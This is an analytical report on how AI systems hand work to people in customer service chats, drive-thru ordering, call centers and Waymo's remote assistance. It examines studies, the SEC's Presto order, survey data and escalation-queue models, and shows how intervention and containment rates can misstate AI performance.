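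However, chats the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth, when each group's drop is weighted by its number of chats. Customers in the AI-only chats came back no more often than their matches, so the researchers suspect that they disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions. Many of them were dissatisfied, but neither the algorithms nor the workers stepped in. A containment target would have counted all of these chats as successes.

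The published data also suggest that Taobao could have avoided many late handoffs by sorting chats better at the start. Combining the number of chats in each group with its mix of topics shows that more than 90% of the after-sales chats the AI started ended with a person, compared with just over half of the payment chats. Sending after-sales questions straight to workers would have cost the company few completed chats. (If Alibaba assigned the topics after the chats ended, some of these chats may have begun as something else.)

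### Effort after the takeover

Wang and colleagues found that workers made less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations and 9.9 when they had stepped in by choice. A language model, used to assess what the workers wrote, rated 44% of workers as proactive after emotional escalations, for example for explaining or following up without being asked, compared with about 57% in the other two groups. Workers also scored lower on seeking information and offering solutions after emotional escalations, but not on empathy.

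The researchers also report slower replies, but the difference from technical escalations is within the margin of error. The largest gap is in the worker's share of the conversation, which was 43% after emotional escalations and 65% after technical ones, mostly because the emotional escalations came later. Dividing the averages suggests that the AI had exchanged messages with the customer about seven times before an emotional escalation and about three times before a technical one. The number of exchanges after the takeover was similar in all three groups, at just over five.

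Wang and colleagues interpret the lower effort as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their actions won't matter. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the workers what they believed. A worker who takes over after seven exchanges may also have fewer questions left to ask, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can send more messages.

The researchers consider timing the main reason that some interventions work better than others. Technical and worker-started handoffs came early, when customers' mood was only moderately negative, and workers put in about the same effort after both. Emotional escalations came late, after frustration had built up. If this is right, workers can still recover a chat they receive early enough, and the timing of a handoff matters more than whether a person or an algorithm starts it.

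### Did late handoffs cause the low ratings?

Alibaba randomized which workers had the AI, so the 0.41-point drop for eligible chats is solid evidence of the new process's overall effect. It did not randomize which chats escalated or when, so the reliability of the comparison between types of escalation depends on how well the researchers matched the chats.

They matched chats on the topic, the customer's history and VIP status, the worker's earlier performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. This makes the chats similar at the start, but it doesn't identify which of the control workers' customers would have become angry later. A first message often contains little more than a greeting or a short question, and customers whose chats later escalated for emotional reasons began in a slightly better mood than those whose chats escalated for technical reasons.

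This can produce a large difference even if the AI does no harm. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry no matter who serves them, and angry customers give an average rating of 2.5 while the rest give 3.6. The average rating for a control worker is then about 3.5. If the researchers match the angry customers in the AI's chats to ordinary control chats, they will find a drop of about one point, close to the 0.93 they reported.

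Selection of this kind can't explain the whole result. Trouble-free chats are more likely to stay with the AI, so selection should make the chats with no handoff look better than they were, yet their ratings fell by 0.86. The AI probably did make customers less satisfied, but nobody knows how much of the lower satisfaction in emotional escalations came from the AI, the delay or the customer. A closer comparison would match emotional escalations to control chats in which the customer also became frustrated. The researchers had the control workers' transcripts, but they tracked customers' mood through the conversation only in chats that the AI had started.

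Pay may also explain why ratings rose for ineligible chats and fell for eligible ones. Before the experiment, workers earned a set amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. The new process kept the bonus for ineligible chats but paid for eligible chats by volume alone. Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether control workers also lost the bonus on eligible chats. If control workers kept it, the experiment changed pay and technology together, and randomization can't separate their effects.

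Pay could affect the handoffs even if both groups had the same pay rule, though it couldn't by itself explain the gap between them. An angry customer takes more work than a calm one for the same fee, which gives a worker a reason to do the minimum. In the data, that minimal effort would look the same as learned helplessness.

The researchers also found that the number of chats workers had open at once did not change, the mix of topics was stable, and customers in both groups were equally likely to leave a rating, although only 17% did. None of these checks deals with pay. The direct way to test timing would be to randomize the handoff trigger, for example by handing over some chats after one failed answer and others after three.

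*Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) reports another e-commerce experiment, which did randomize how people worked with AI. Under reactive oversight, people stepped in when the AI went wrong, while under informed reliance they drew on the AI in their own work. Informed reliance produced better service, especially on complex questions and before a purchase, though language models rated the service, not customers. This fits the idea that it is hard to use people well by having them rescue failed chats.

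### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Taobao's workers supervised some chats while handling others themselves. Wang and colleagues discuss the alternative of having specialists supervise the AI full-time while other workers handle the ineligible chats.

Specialists could watch more closely and step in before a customer lost patience. On Taobao, workers started only about a fifth of the handoffs, perhaps because they were busy with other chats. But specialists would spend their days with customers the AI had already failed to help. Lu asks "who wants that?" and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for these workers. Specialists might also see fewer ordinary customer problems and become less skilled at solving them (discussed in the section on skill).

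Mixed roles keep workers practiced and may have produced the better ratings in ineligible chats. Their main drawback is that workers notice trouble later, which Wang and colleagues suggest could be reduced by algorithms that detect frustration sooner. They do not recommend either mixed roles or specialists for every company. The experiment tested only mixed roles, so the advantages of specialists remain a prediction.

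The net effect on ratings also depends on how much of the work the AI does. On Taobao, a gain of 0.09 points on about 94% of chats outweighed a loss of 0.41 on the 6% that were eligible for the AI. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would fall once more than about 18% of chats were eligible. The effects would probably change, since the AI dates from May 2024 and today's models are much more capable. But a company that gives its AI half of its chats can't assume that a small gain on the other half will make up for unhappy customers.

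### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish buy now, pay later company, made the best-known attempt to have an AI handle most customer service chats. It announced the results in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that they had changed how the company hired. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two-thirds of Klarna's chats and the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

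These results look much better than Taobao's, but Klarna published no comparison between similar chats. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that customers had often contacted the company with simple questions, such as whether they had paid. If the AI answered those and human agents handled the rest, the AI would be faster on average even if it were no better than a person at any given question. The launch figures also omit how many chats the AI passed on to a person.

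Chain Store Age reported that customers could already choose a live agent at launch. Gergely Orosz, an outside engineer who tried the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents and then quickly passed him to a person. He described it as "basically" a filter in front of customer support.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality." He promised that there would "be always a human if you want." The change was modest, though *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported it as a reversal. Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first."

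Siemiatkowski soon disputed the headlines, saying the company was giving AI more customer service work, not less (OODA Loop, *Klarna CEO*). That November he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (GPA, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025).

The plan he described in early 2026 has AI answer the easy questions while people provide what he calls a "VIP experience." CX Dive, a trade publication, reported that Klarna was recruiting some of its agents from its own customers and that he called satisfaction with them "through the roof," without giving a figure. According to CX Foundation (2026), when the interviewer objected that human agents are often poorly prepared for that level of service, he replied that customers already understand the product and how other customers feel.

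The word "VIP" leaves some doubt about who will get to talk to a person. When Siemiatkowski used it at a London event in 2025, the technology news site ITPro saw a risk of two-tier service. If only valuable customers could reach a person, the handoff boundary would depend on the customer's status rather than the difficulty of the case. In 2026, however, he said that Klarna should offer human contact to everyone who wants it.

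Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes a narrower arrangement. The AI assistant is available around the clock in more than 25 markets, and customers can ask to talk to a person or request a callback if it can't resolve their issue. Read literally, this means customers can reach a person only after the assistant has failed, whereas the May 2025 promise required only that they wanted to. The difference matters most to customers who know from the start that their problem is unusual.

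### Customers' access to a person

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a human agent. Half of the respondents also said that such AI made their interactions easier, so hostility to the technology doesn't fully explain the demand for human agents. For customers unwilling to use AI, the ability to switch to a person was the change most likely to change their minds.

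Because a survey answer commits them to nothing, people may call an option essential that they would rarely use. That is partly a reason to offer customers a way to reach a person, since it costs the company little if few use it and may make the others more willing to start with the AI. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, advises companies not to make AI a compulsory first step for every issue. He says that customers who have to go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. A company that delays handoffs to raise containment this month may therefore have fewer customers willing to try its AI next month.

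Many customers have also tried an AI before they contact the company. Gartner's respondents were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. If the company hands such a customer to a person after two failed attempts, the customer may already have had three or four. The questions that still reach the company are likely to be harder, or to need access to the customer's account.

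European law guarantees a human option in some cases. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a way of contacting them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. When a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract, consumers have a right to talk to a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive required EU countries to apply this rule from June 19, 2026. Neither law limits how many times the AI can fail or how long customers can be kept waiting, so a company may be able to comply and still make customers try the AI several times first.

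## Counting human involvement at drive-thrus

A drive-thru customer who gets stuck with an AI is never far from a person, because the crew works in the same building and has to hand over the food. Restaurant chains and their suppliers often cite a low rate of crew intervention as evidence that the AI works. That rate depends on which actions and which people a company counts.

### What counts as an intervention

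People can correct an AI's order at several points. A crew member with a headset can take over the conversation. A remote worker can enter or change the order without the customer hearing them. At the window, an employee can replace a wrong drink. Customers also correct the AI by repeating what they said, but intervention rates don't include these corrections.

Suppose an AI takes 100 orders. The crew takes over 10 of them, remote workers correct 25 others, and employees at the window fix 6 more. Another 5 customers drive away with the wrong food. The intervention rate is 10% if the company counts only crew takeovers, 35% if it adds the remote workers, and 41% if it adds the repairs at the window. The AI got 54 orders right without human help, but the company could truthfully report that 90% needed no crew takeover. The 5 wrong orders count as successes under all three rates because nobody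 stepped in.

### Presto's 95%

Presto, the drive-thru voice company, counted only the restaurant crew's involvement as human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In January 2023, Presto told investors that its Presto Voice product had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. In filings around the same time, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. But the first version of its own technology, which it had begun to sell in September 2022, needed a remote worker to enter every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India. After the worker entered the order, the software read a confirmation back to the customer.

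In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone. Remote workers still entered about 70% of its orders until at least December, and most restaurants using Presto's own technology still had the first version then.

In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. Executives then discussed whether "intervention rate" or another term would be better. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work." The SEC found that Presto explained the role of its remote workers only after learning of the investigation. A financial analyst who covered the stock had assumed that the published rates counted any human involvement.

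Even the crew-only figure was lower than investors had heard. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across restaurants using its own technology, and reached 95% only at some of them. The crew stepped in on about 15% of orders, although remote workers had entered most of those orders. A crew intervention rate therefore reflects the remote workers' mistakes and delays, and errors in the text they worked from, as well as the AI's performance.

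Some of the earlier claims concerned a different system, made by Hi Auto, which ran every Presto Voice unit in commercial use until September 2022. Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% for these units, using data from Hi Auto that it had not independently verified. According to the SEC, Presto's executives understood that human agents also supported Hi Auto's system to some extent.

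### Did the remote workers step in too early?

In 2024, Presto began testing a version called Pure AI, which had no remote workers. Restaurant Dive reported that the software would involve a restaurant employee only when it detected that it couldn't complete an order. Presto did not answer the publication's question about how it had made the system more autonomous.

Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reports that Presto changed the system's confidence settings so that it would continue for longer before asking for help. Gee Lefevre, Presto's interim chief executive, argued that remote workers had been stepping in too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was and kept it from learning to handle unusual orders. Presto warned the restaurants in the test that the new version would probably do worse at first.

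Lefevre was probably right that the 70% figure overstated how often the AI needed help. When a worker takes over an order, nobody finds out whether the AI would have got it right after asking one more question.

The argument about learning is weaker. A worker who enters the correct order gives developers a correct answer to train on, and the AI could produce its own version in the background for comparison. This is less useful for a long conversation, because the customer's replies depend on what the system asks, so some failures appear only when the AI continues the conversation. But as in content moderation, an AI working alone gets no correction for a mistake unless somebody records it, and an employee who replaces a wrong drink during the lunch rush may not record the mistake.

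A worker could instead have checked the order after the AI finished taking it and before it reached the kitchen. The AI would have encountered the unusual orders, and the customer would usually have received the right food. But Presto would still have had to pay the worker, and it was short of money. It had told investors in February 2024 that there was substantial doubt about its future, and Lefevre described human-supported AI as accurate but costly.

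Lefevre said Pure AI's efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with remote workers, but declined to give exact numbers. Fewer handoffs alone would not have proved him right, because lowering the confidence the AI needs to proceed without help reduces handoffs even if it understands customers no better. He would also have needed to show that orders were at least as accurate. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares that August.

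### What mystery shoppers found

Mystery shoppers avoid part of this problem because they know what they ordered and can check the bag. Intouch Insight, a company that sends them to restaurants, tested AI ordering three times in 2025 and 2026, with 120 visits each time. In the first test, *Emerging Experiences* (2025), each shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink, and asked for at least one change. The next two tests were part of the company's annual drive-thru studies, *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026).

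| | January 2025 | June–July 2025 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took the whole order | 89 visits (74%) | 72% | 77 visits (64%) |
| Employee stepped in after the AI began | 26 visits (22%) | 21% | 15 visits (13%) |
| Neither | 5 visits | 7% | 28 visits |
| Correct orders at AI sites | 83% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The percentages are of all visits. In the summer 2025 figures, "neither" means that the AI only greeted the customer. In the 2026 figures, it means that the AI took no part in the order.

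These rates cover only interventions a customer can notice. A shopper can't hear a remote worker typing, so a restaurant with Presto's first system could have seemed fully automated.

The 22% average for January 2025 combines very different rates across chains. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives the rates as 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. With 40 visits per chain, that is 1, 12 and 13 interventions. Taco Bell and Wendy's differ by a single visit. Bojangles, a chicken chain that uses Hi Auto's system, is too far below both for the difference to plausibly be due to sampling.

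Intouch Insight's accuracy figures don't support the idea that the chain with the fewest interventions had the best system, though The Next Web interprets the 3% as a sign of mature technology. Only 78% of orders at Bojangles were correct, compared with 80% at Wendy's and 93% at Taco Bell. Shoppers at Bojangles received about nine wrong orders and saw one intervention, while those at Taco Bell received about three wrong orders and saw 12. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance in samples this small, and kitchen mistakes also lower the accuracy figures. Bojangles did have the highest share of shoppers who called the interaction easy and smooth, at 67%, but customers can find a conversation pleasant even when the AI has misunderstood them.

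In January 2025, the AI's failure to handle changes to menu items accounted for 65% of inaccurate orders. One shopper heard the AI add five salads and had to speak up before an employee confirmed that the order was for one of each item. The customer found the error, but a standard intervention rate would count only the employee's correction.

### Accuracy when employees step in

In the summer of 2025, 81% of orders that the AI took alone were correct, compared with 95% of orders that an employee took over partway through. Intouch Insight concluded that employees remain essential for complex orders.

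That may be true, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Employees took over only about two dozen orders, so one more mistake would have lowered the 95% by about four points. The two groups also don't cleanly separate AI work from human work. If an employee overhears a mistake and corrects it, the order moves from the first group to the second. The first group keeps every AI mistake that nobody noticed in time, so its accuracy would be lower than the second group's even if employees were no better than the AI at taking an order from the start.

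Employees who took whole orders at ordinary drive-thrus that summer got them right 87% of the time, which is closer to the AI's 81% than to 95%. A person who joins after the AI has failed knows that something is wrong and usually has a specific item to ask about. This is an advantage of a late handoff, which at a drive-thru delays the customer by seconds instead of putting them through the long exchanges seen at Taobao.

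### One year, three completion rates

In 2026, shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The AI took some or all of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 of those orders. It completed 64% of all the orders, or 84% of those in which it took part.

Whether the AI seems to have improved depends on which figure is used. The share of all visits that it finished fell from 72% in 2025 to 64%. Among orders that it at least began to take, the share it finished rose from about 77% to 84%, so the intervention rate fell from about 23% to 16%. The second comparison is the better test of the software, though a change of that size could be due to chance. The first better measures how much of the restaurants' work the AI did.

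The 40% completion rate cited earlier, double the previous year's, is a third figure for the same three chains. It comes from QSR Magazine, a restaurant trade publication. PYMNTS describes the denominator as the AI interactions that mystery shoppers observed. The rate would equal about 37 completed orders if that means Intouch's 92 orders, or 48 if it means all 120 visits, both well below 77.

The previous year's rate doesn't match either. Half of 40% is 20%, but Intouch reported that the AI took 72% of orders alone in the summer of 2025. QSR Magazine may have drawn on different visits or used a stricter definition of completion. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest study, lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" among its topics, so the mismatch could come from differences in what counts as AI. Without the number of orders and the definition behind the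 40%, nobody can use that figure to correct Intouch's figures or measure progress from them.

The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret. The AI sites got 109 of 120 orders right (90.8%), ten more than in 2025, a borderline significant increase. That total includes the 28 orders in which the AI took no part. Even if employees got all 28 right, 81 of the other 92 would have been correct (88%), still above the previous year's rate for AI sites. The AI sites were also slightly more accurate than the 89.3% average for the main study of 13 chains.

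Customers still corrected some errors themselves. Intouch Insight reports that nearly three in ten had to repeat part of their order, down from 34% at AI sites in 2025. One shopper who asked for chili instead of fries received both and paid for the extra side. The shopper blamed the AI, which had apparently defaulted to fries.

### Where the chains stand

Among these chains with published counts, Taco Bell has the largest rollout. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that the chain uses voice AI from the vendor Omilia at more than 890 drive-thrus in 38 states. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) describes how videos of absurd orders, such as 18,000 cups of water, made the chain reconsider in 2025, but it has evidently kept expanding since. An executive at its parent company, Yum Brands, says the AI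 makes the job easier and helps keep employees. Omilia reports early signs of lower turnover, but both companies have an interest in the claim.

Checkers and Rally's intends to have voice AI at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027. As of December 2026, its system had processed more than 11 million orders that year, and it can switch between English and Spanish within one order. PYMNTS' summary does not include the starting level for the halving of crew interventions mentioned earlier. At 1.1 million orders a month, a fall from 20% to 10% would mean 110,000 fewer interventions, and a fall from 2% to 1% would mean 11,000 fewer.

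Wendy's has used its FreshAI system since 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that the chain's chief financial officer, Ken Cook, wants to keep developing its digital experience.

In 2024, McDonald's ended a failed test of voice ordering with IBM, after trying the technology in more than 100 US restaurants. Sataua reports that McDonald's is now testing Archy, which takes orders in English and Spanish and which the company says is accurate more than 90% of the time. In Intouch's 2025 study, 86% of ordinary McDonald's orders were correct, but Intouch checked what ended up in the bag, so the errors it counted included the kitchen's mistakes. The two figures are comparable only if McDonald's measures accuracy the same way.

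Archy is part of ArchIQ, a larger system that will start to reach US restaurants in 2027. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window. A scale could catch a burger left out by the kitchen or the person packing the bag. But it would compare the bag with the order in the system, so if Archy recorded one burger when the customer asked for two, the weight would match and the scale would miss the mistake.

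Chick-fil-A has decided against AI order takers, though it is still exploring AI behind the scenes. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC that the chain will not replace the interaction between employees and customers because hospitality matters too much. The chain had the slowest drive-thrus in Intouch's 2026 study, at 7 minutes and 6 seconds per visit, yet 98% of shoppers were satisfied. Because the decision is based on a judgment about what customers value, more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily change it.

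### When the intervention rate falls

If the intervention rate halves, as it did at Checkers and Rally's, the AI may have improved or the crew may have stopped listening. In an invented example, an AI takes 1,000 orders at a restaurant. At first, it asks for help with 50 and makes mistakes on 150 others, of which the crew overhears and corrects 100.

| | At first | AI improves | Crew stops listening |
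|---|---|---|---|
| AI asks for help | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| AI makes a mistake without asking | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Crew overhears and corrects the mistake | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Intervention rate | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Mistakes the crew misses | 50 | 25 | 125 |

The intervention rate halves in both cases. In one, missed mistakes also halve, and in the other they rise by 150%.

Crews have good reasons to stop listening. Chains promote voice AI as a way to free employees from the headset, which PYMNTS calls the hardest job at a Taco Bell during the dinner rush. But an employee who is packing bags instead of listening won't hear the AI mistakenly add five salads to an order. The restaurant then depends on the AI to detect its own mistakes or on the customer to object.

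A crew can also lower the intervention rate by switching the AI off when orders are hardest, which is close to Taco Bell's idea of using staff at busy times. Suppose employees intervene in 30% of a restaurant's 300 rush orders and 10% of its 700 other orders, for an overall rate of 16%. If employees take all the rush orders instead, the rate for orders the AI takes drops to 10%, but the share of all orders involving an employee rises from 16% to 37%. This may be a sensible way to run the restaurant, but the lower rate would not be evidence that the software had improved.

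Intouch's results for 2025 and 2026 fit the hopeful explanation better. Among orders the AI began to take, the intervention rate appears to have fallen while accuracy at AI sites rose. If crews had merely stopped listening, accuracy should have fallen. The Bojangles figures from January 2025, with one intervention and about nine wrong orders, look more like the result of an inattentive crew, although an AI that rarely detects its own mistakes would also produce them.

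Checkers and Rally's can't settle the question from the halved rate alone. The chain would need to compare a random sample of recorded conversations, including those in which no employee stepped in, with the orders its system entered. It could also count the meals that employees remake at the window. To find out whether crews are listening, it could run a form of seeded test, sending mystery shoppers to place orders that the AI is known to get wrong and recording how often an employee speaks up before the customer does.

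## Shifts, surges and limited staff

A handoff boundary works only if someone is free to take the cases the AI hands over. At a drive-thru, the crew is already in the building, but a call center has to decide in advance how many people to put on each shift, usually without knowing how many calls the AI will hand over.

### The arithmetic of a handoff rate

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 calls an hour and hands 10% of them to people, who spend ten minutes on each. Twenty workers can take 120 calls an hour, enough to keep up with the 100 that arrive. If the handoff rate rises to 15%, 150 calls arrive and the queue grows by 30 an hour. After three hours, 90 callers are waiting, and the last of them faces a 45-minute wait. Even if the rate then falls back to 10%, the queue shrinks by only 20 calls an hour and takes four and a half hours to clear.

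The AI finishes only slightly fewer calls, 850 instead of 900, but the human workload rises by half. The center would need 25 workers to keep up and 30 to have as much slack as before.

Waits lengthen well before the team reaches its limit. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, treats escalations as a queue and applies a standard formula from call-center planning:

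average wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

How long a case waits for a human depends on the number of workers, how quickly they finish cases and how often new cases arrive. With 20 workers, the average wait is about one minute when 10% of cases are handed off, nearly four minutes at 11% and more than nine at 11.5%. At 12%, the average wait never stabilizes. Besanson concludes that a company can't set its escalation rule independently of its staffing.

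The handoff rate also leaves out work that comes back later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an overloaded team and finds that AI can stabilize the queue only if it lowers the total human time per case, including time spent fixing errors that slipped through. In the call center, suppose 5% of the 900 calls the AI finishes each hour lead to a second call that a person has to take. Those 45 extra calls an hour overload the team, even though the handoff rate is still 10%.

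### Why handoffs come in clusters

Handoffs can surge because a single event, such as a storm, a new product or a billing fault, can prompt many calls at once that are unfamiliar to the AI. If each call instead had an independent 10% chance of a handoff, the hourly number would usually stay between about 80 and 120 and would almost never reach 150.

The group doesn't have to be very large. If 100 of the 1,000 calls are about a billing fault and the AI hands over 60 of them, along with 10% of the other 900, the workers get 150 calls. A real fault would probably also bring in extra callers. A sudden loss of staff has the same effect as a surge in cases, as YouTube found when its reviewers went home in 2020 because of the pandemic.

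### Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

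Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (Some accounts mistakenly reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles.) Waymo says that dark signals did not cause all of these stops, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

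Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the whole fleet were on the road, each car would get an average of 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour. A staff this small can be enough because cars usually need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

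The surge also reached the Waymo staff who answer the company's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that a state law gave operators until July 1, 2026, to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

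Several of Waymo's fixes deal with the requests themselves. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context so that it asks for help less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This approach makes sense for clustered handoffs because one human decision can settle many cases with the same cause. Similarly, a call center supervisor could write one answer about a billing fault for the AI to give every caller who asks about it. Some clusters are harder to resolve. Bryant Walker Smith notes in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may not know which one to move first.

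Fewer requests also mean less human checking at dark signals. How much this matters depends on how often an agent's answer changed what the car did. Outsiders lack even the more basic figure of how often remote staff intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions but none disclosed it. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could add remote staff when demand rose, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had hired for surges.

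### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Another way to deal with a surge is to hand over fewer cases as the queue grows. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites the restaurant booking company OpenTable, whose customer service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when the team is stretched.

The fixed-threshold rule applies the same standard for review however busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that this overloads reviewers at busy times and underuses them at quiet ones. In their model, a platform estimates how much a review would delay other posts from the number of similar posts already waiting. It sends a post to review only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the AI outweighs that delay. The platform also keeps a priority place for one post at a time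 from a category the AI still judges poorly, so that it continues to get the labels it needs during busy periods.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider what happens if the AI also becomes less reliable. Their model has two state variables: *q*, the number of cases waiting for or under review, and *θ*, the AI's current reliability. In a period of "drift", the same risk score means a higher expected cost of errors. When a case with risk score *s* arrives, the best policy hands it over if

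*c*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ *h* + [*V*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)].

The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI decide. On the right, *h* is the fee for a review and *V* is the expected future cost of running the system, so the difference in brackets is how much *V* rises when one more case joins the queue. Because *s* measures risk rather than confidence, a higher threshold sends fewer cases to people.

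Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy is always a cutoff on risk, and that this cutoff never falls as the queue grows. Under an extra assumption, they also prove that it never rises when the AI becomes less reliable. A less reliable AI is a reason to hand over more cases, but it also makes reviewers' time more valuable, which is a reason to save that time for the riskiest cases. They assume that the first effect is always at least as strong as the second.

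This assumption is hard to satisfy. In the paper's simulation, the AI's expected error cost is 50*s*² in normal periods and 100*s*² in drift, so drift adds almost nothing to the cost of very low-risk cases. The assumption therefore holds only if a place in the queue costs no more during drift than at other times, which is unlikely when reviewers are in greater demand. The simulated cutoff did fall during drift, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why.

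When the AI gets worse, people could see more cases or fewer. With a review fee of 2 and a queue price of 6, the cutoff in normal periods is 0.40, because 50 × 0.40² = 8. During drift, the cutoff falls to 0.28 if the queue price stays at 6, but remains at 0.40 if the price rises to 14. If the price rises further, people see fewer cases than they did before the drift.

### Problems with the simulation

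In the simulation, ten cases arrived each minute, and five reviewers could each finish 1.2 a minute. Drift was present about a fifth of the time.

| Policy | Average cost | Average cases waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold depends on backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold depends on backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

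Wang and Rachev report that the last policy, which they call optimal, costs 55% less than the fixed threshold. That comparison isn't credible because the fixed threshold was far too high. It left five reviewers with an average of 0.22 cases among them, so they were idle about 96% of the time.

Under the published settings, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would send reviewers 4.2 cases a minute, well within their capacity of six. It would cost about 23 a minute, made up of 12.5 for the AI's errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay. The same calculation gives about 57 for the fixed threshold tested in the paper, close to the reported figure. Since the 0.3 threshold appears to beat the supposedly optimal policy, either the simulation or its published settings must contain a mistake. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although 5 × 1.2 is 6.

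The other comparison in the table may have the same problem. If that comparison is right, accounting for the AI's reliability nearly halves severe errors but lowers the total cost by only 3.5%. A manager who judged the policy by total cost might not think it worthwhile.

### Oversight when the AI is least reliable

Raising the threshold can keep the queue short while hiding a large increase in unreviewed errors. In an invented example, the call center's AI normally has low confidence in 100 of its 1,000 cases an hour and hands them to people. It gets 30 of those wrong, along with nine of the other 900, so people see 77% of its errors. After a new product launches, the AI has low confidence in 250 cases an hour and gets 100 of them wrong, along with 15 of the other 750.

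The staff can't take 250 cases an hour, so the system raises the threshold and hands over only the 110 riskiest, which contain 55 errors. The other 60 errors go through without review, compared with nine before the launch, and people now see only 48% of the AI's errors. A manager who watched only the handoff rate and the average wait would have little reason to worry, because handoffs have risen only from 10% to 11% of cases and the wait is still under four minutes.

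Reviewing the riskiest cases is still the best use of limited staff. How to handle the other 140 doubtful cases depends on how much harm waiting would do. Besanson argues that the system should refuse an action if nobody can respond while the action is still reversible, because automatic approval would make escalation meaningless whenever staff are busy. In one of his examples, the system blocks a purchase order of €50,000 or more if nobody approves it within ten minutes.

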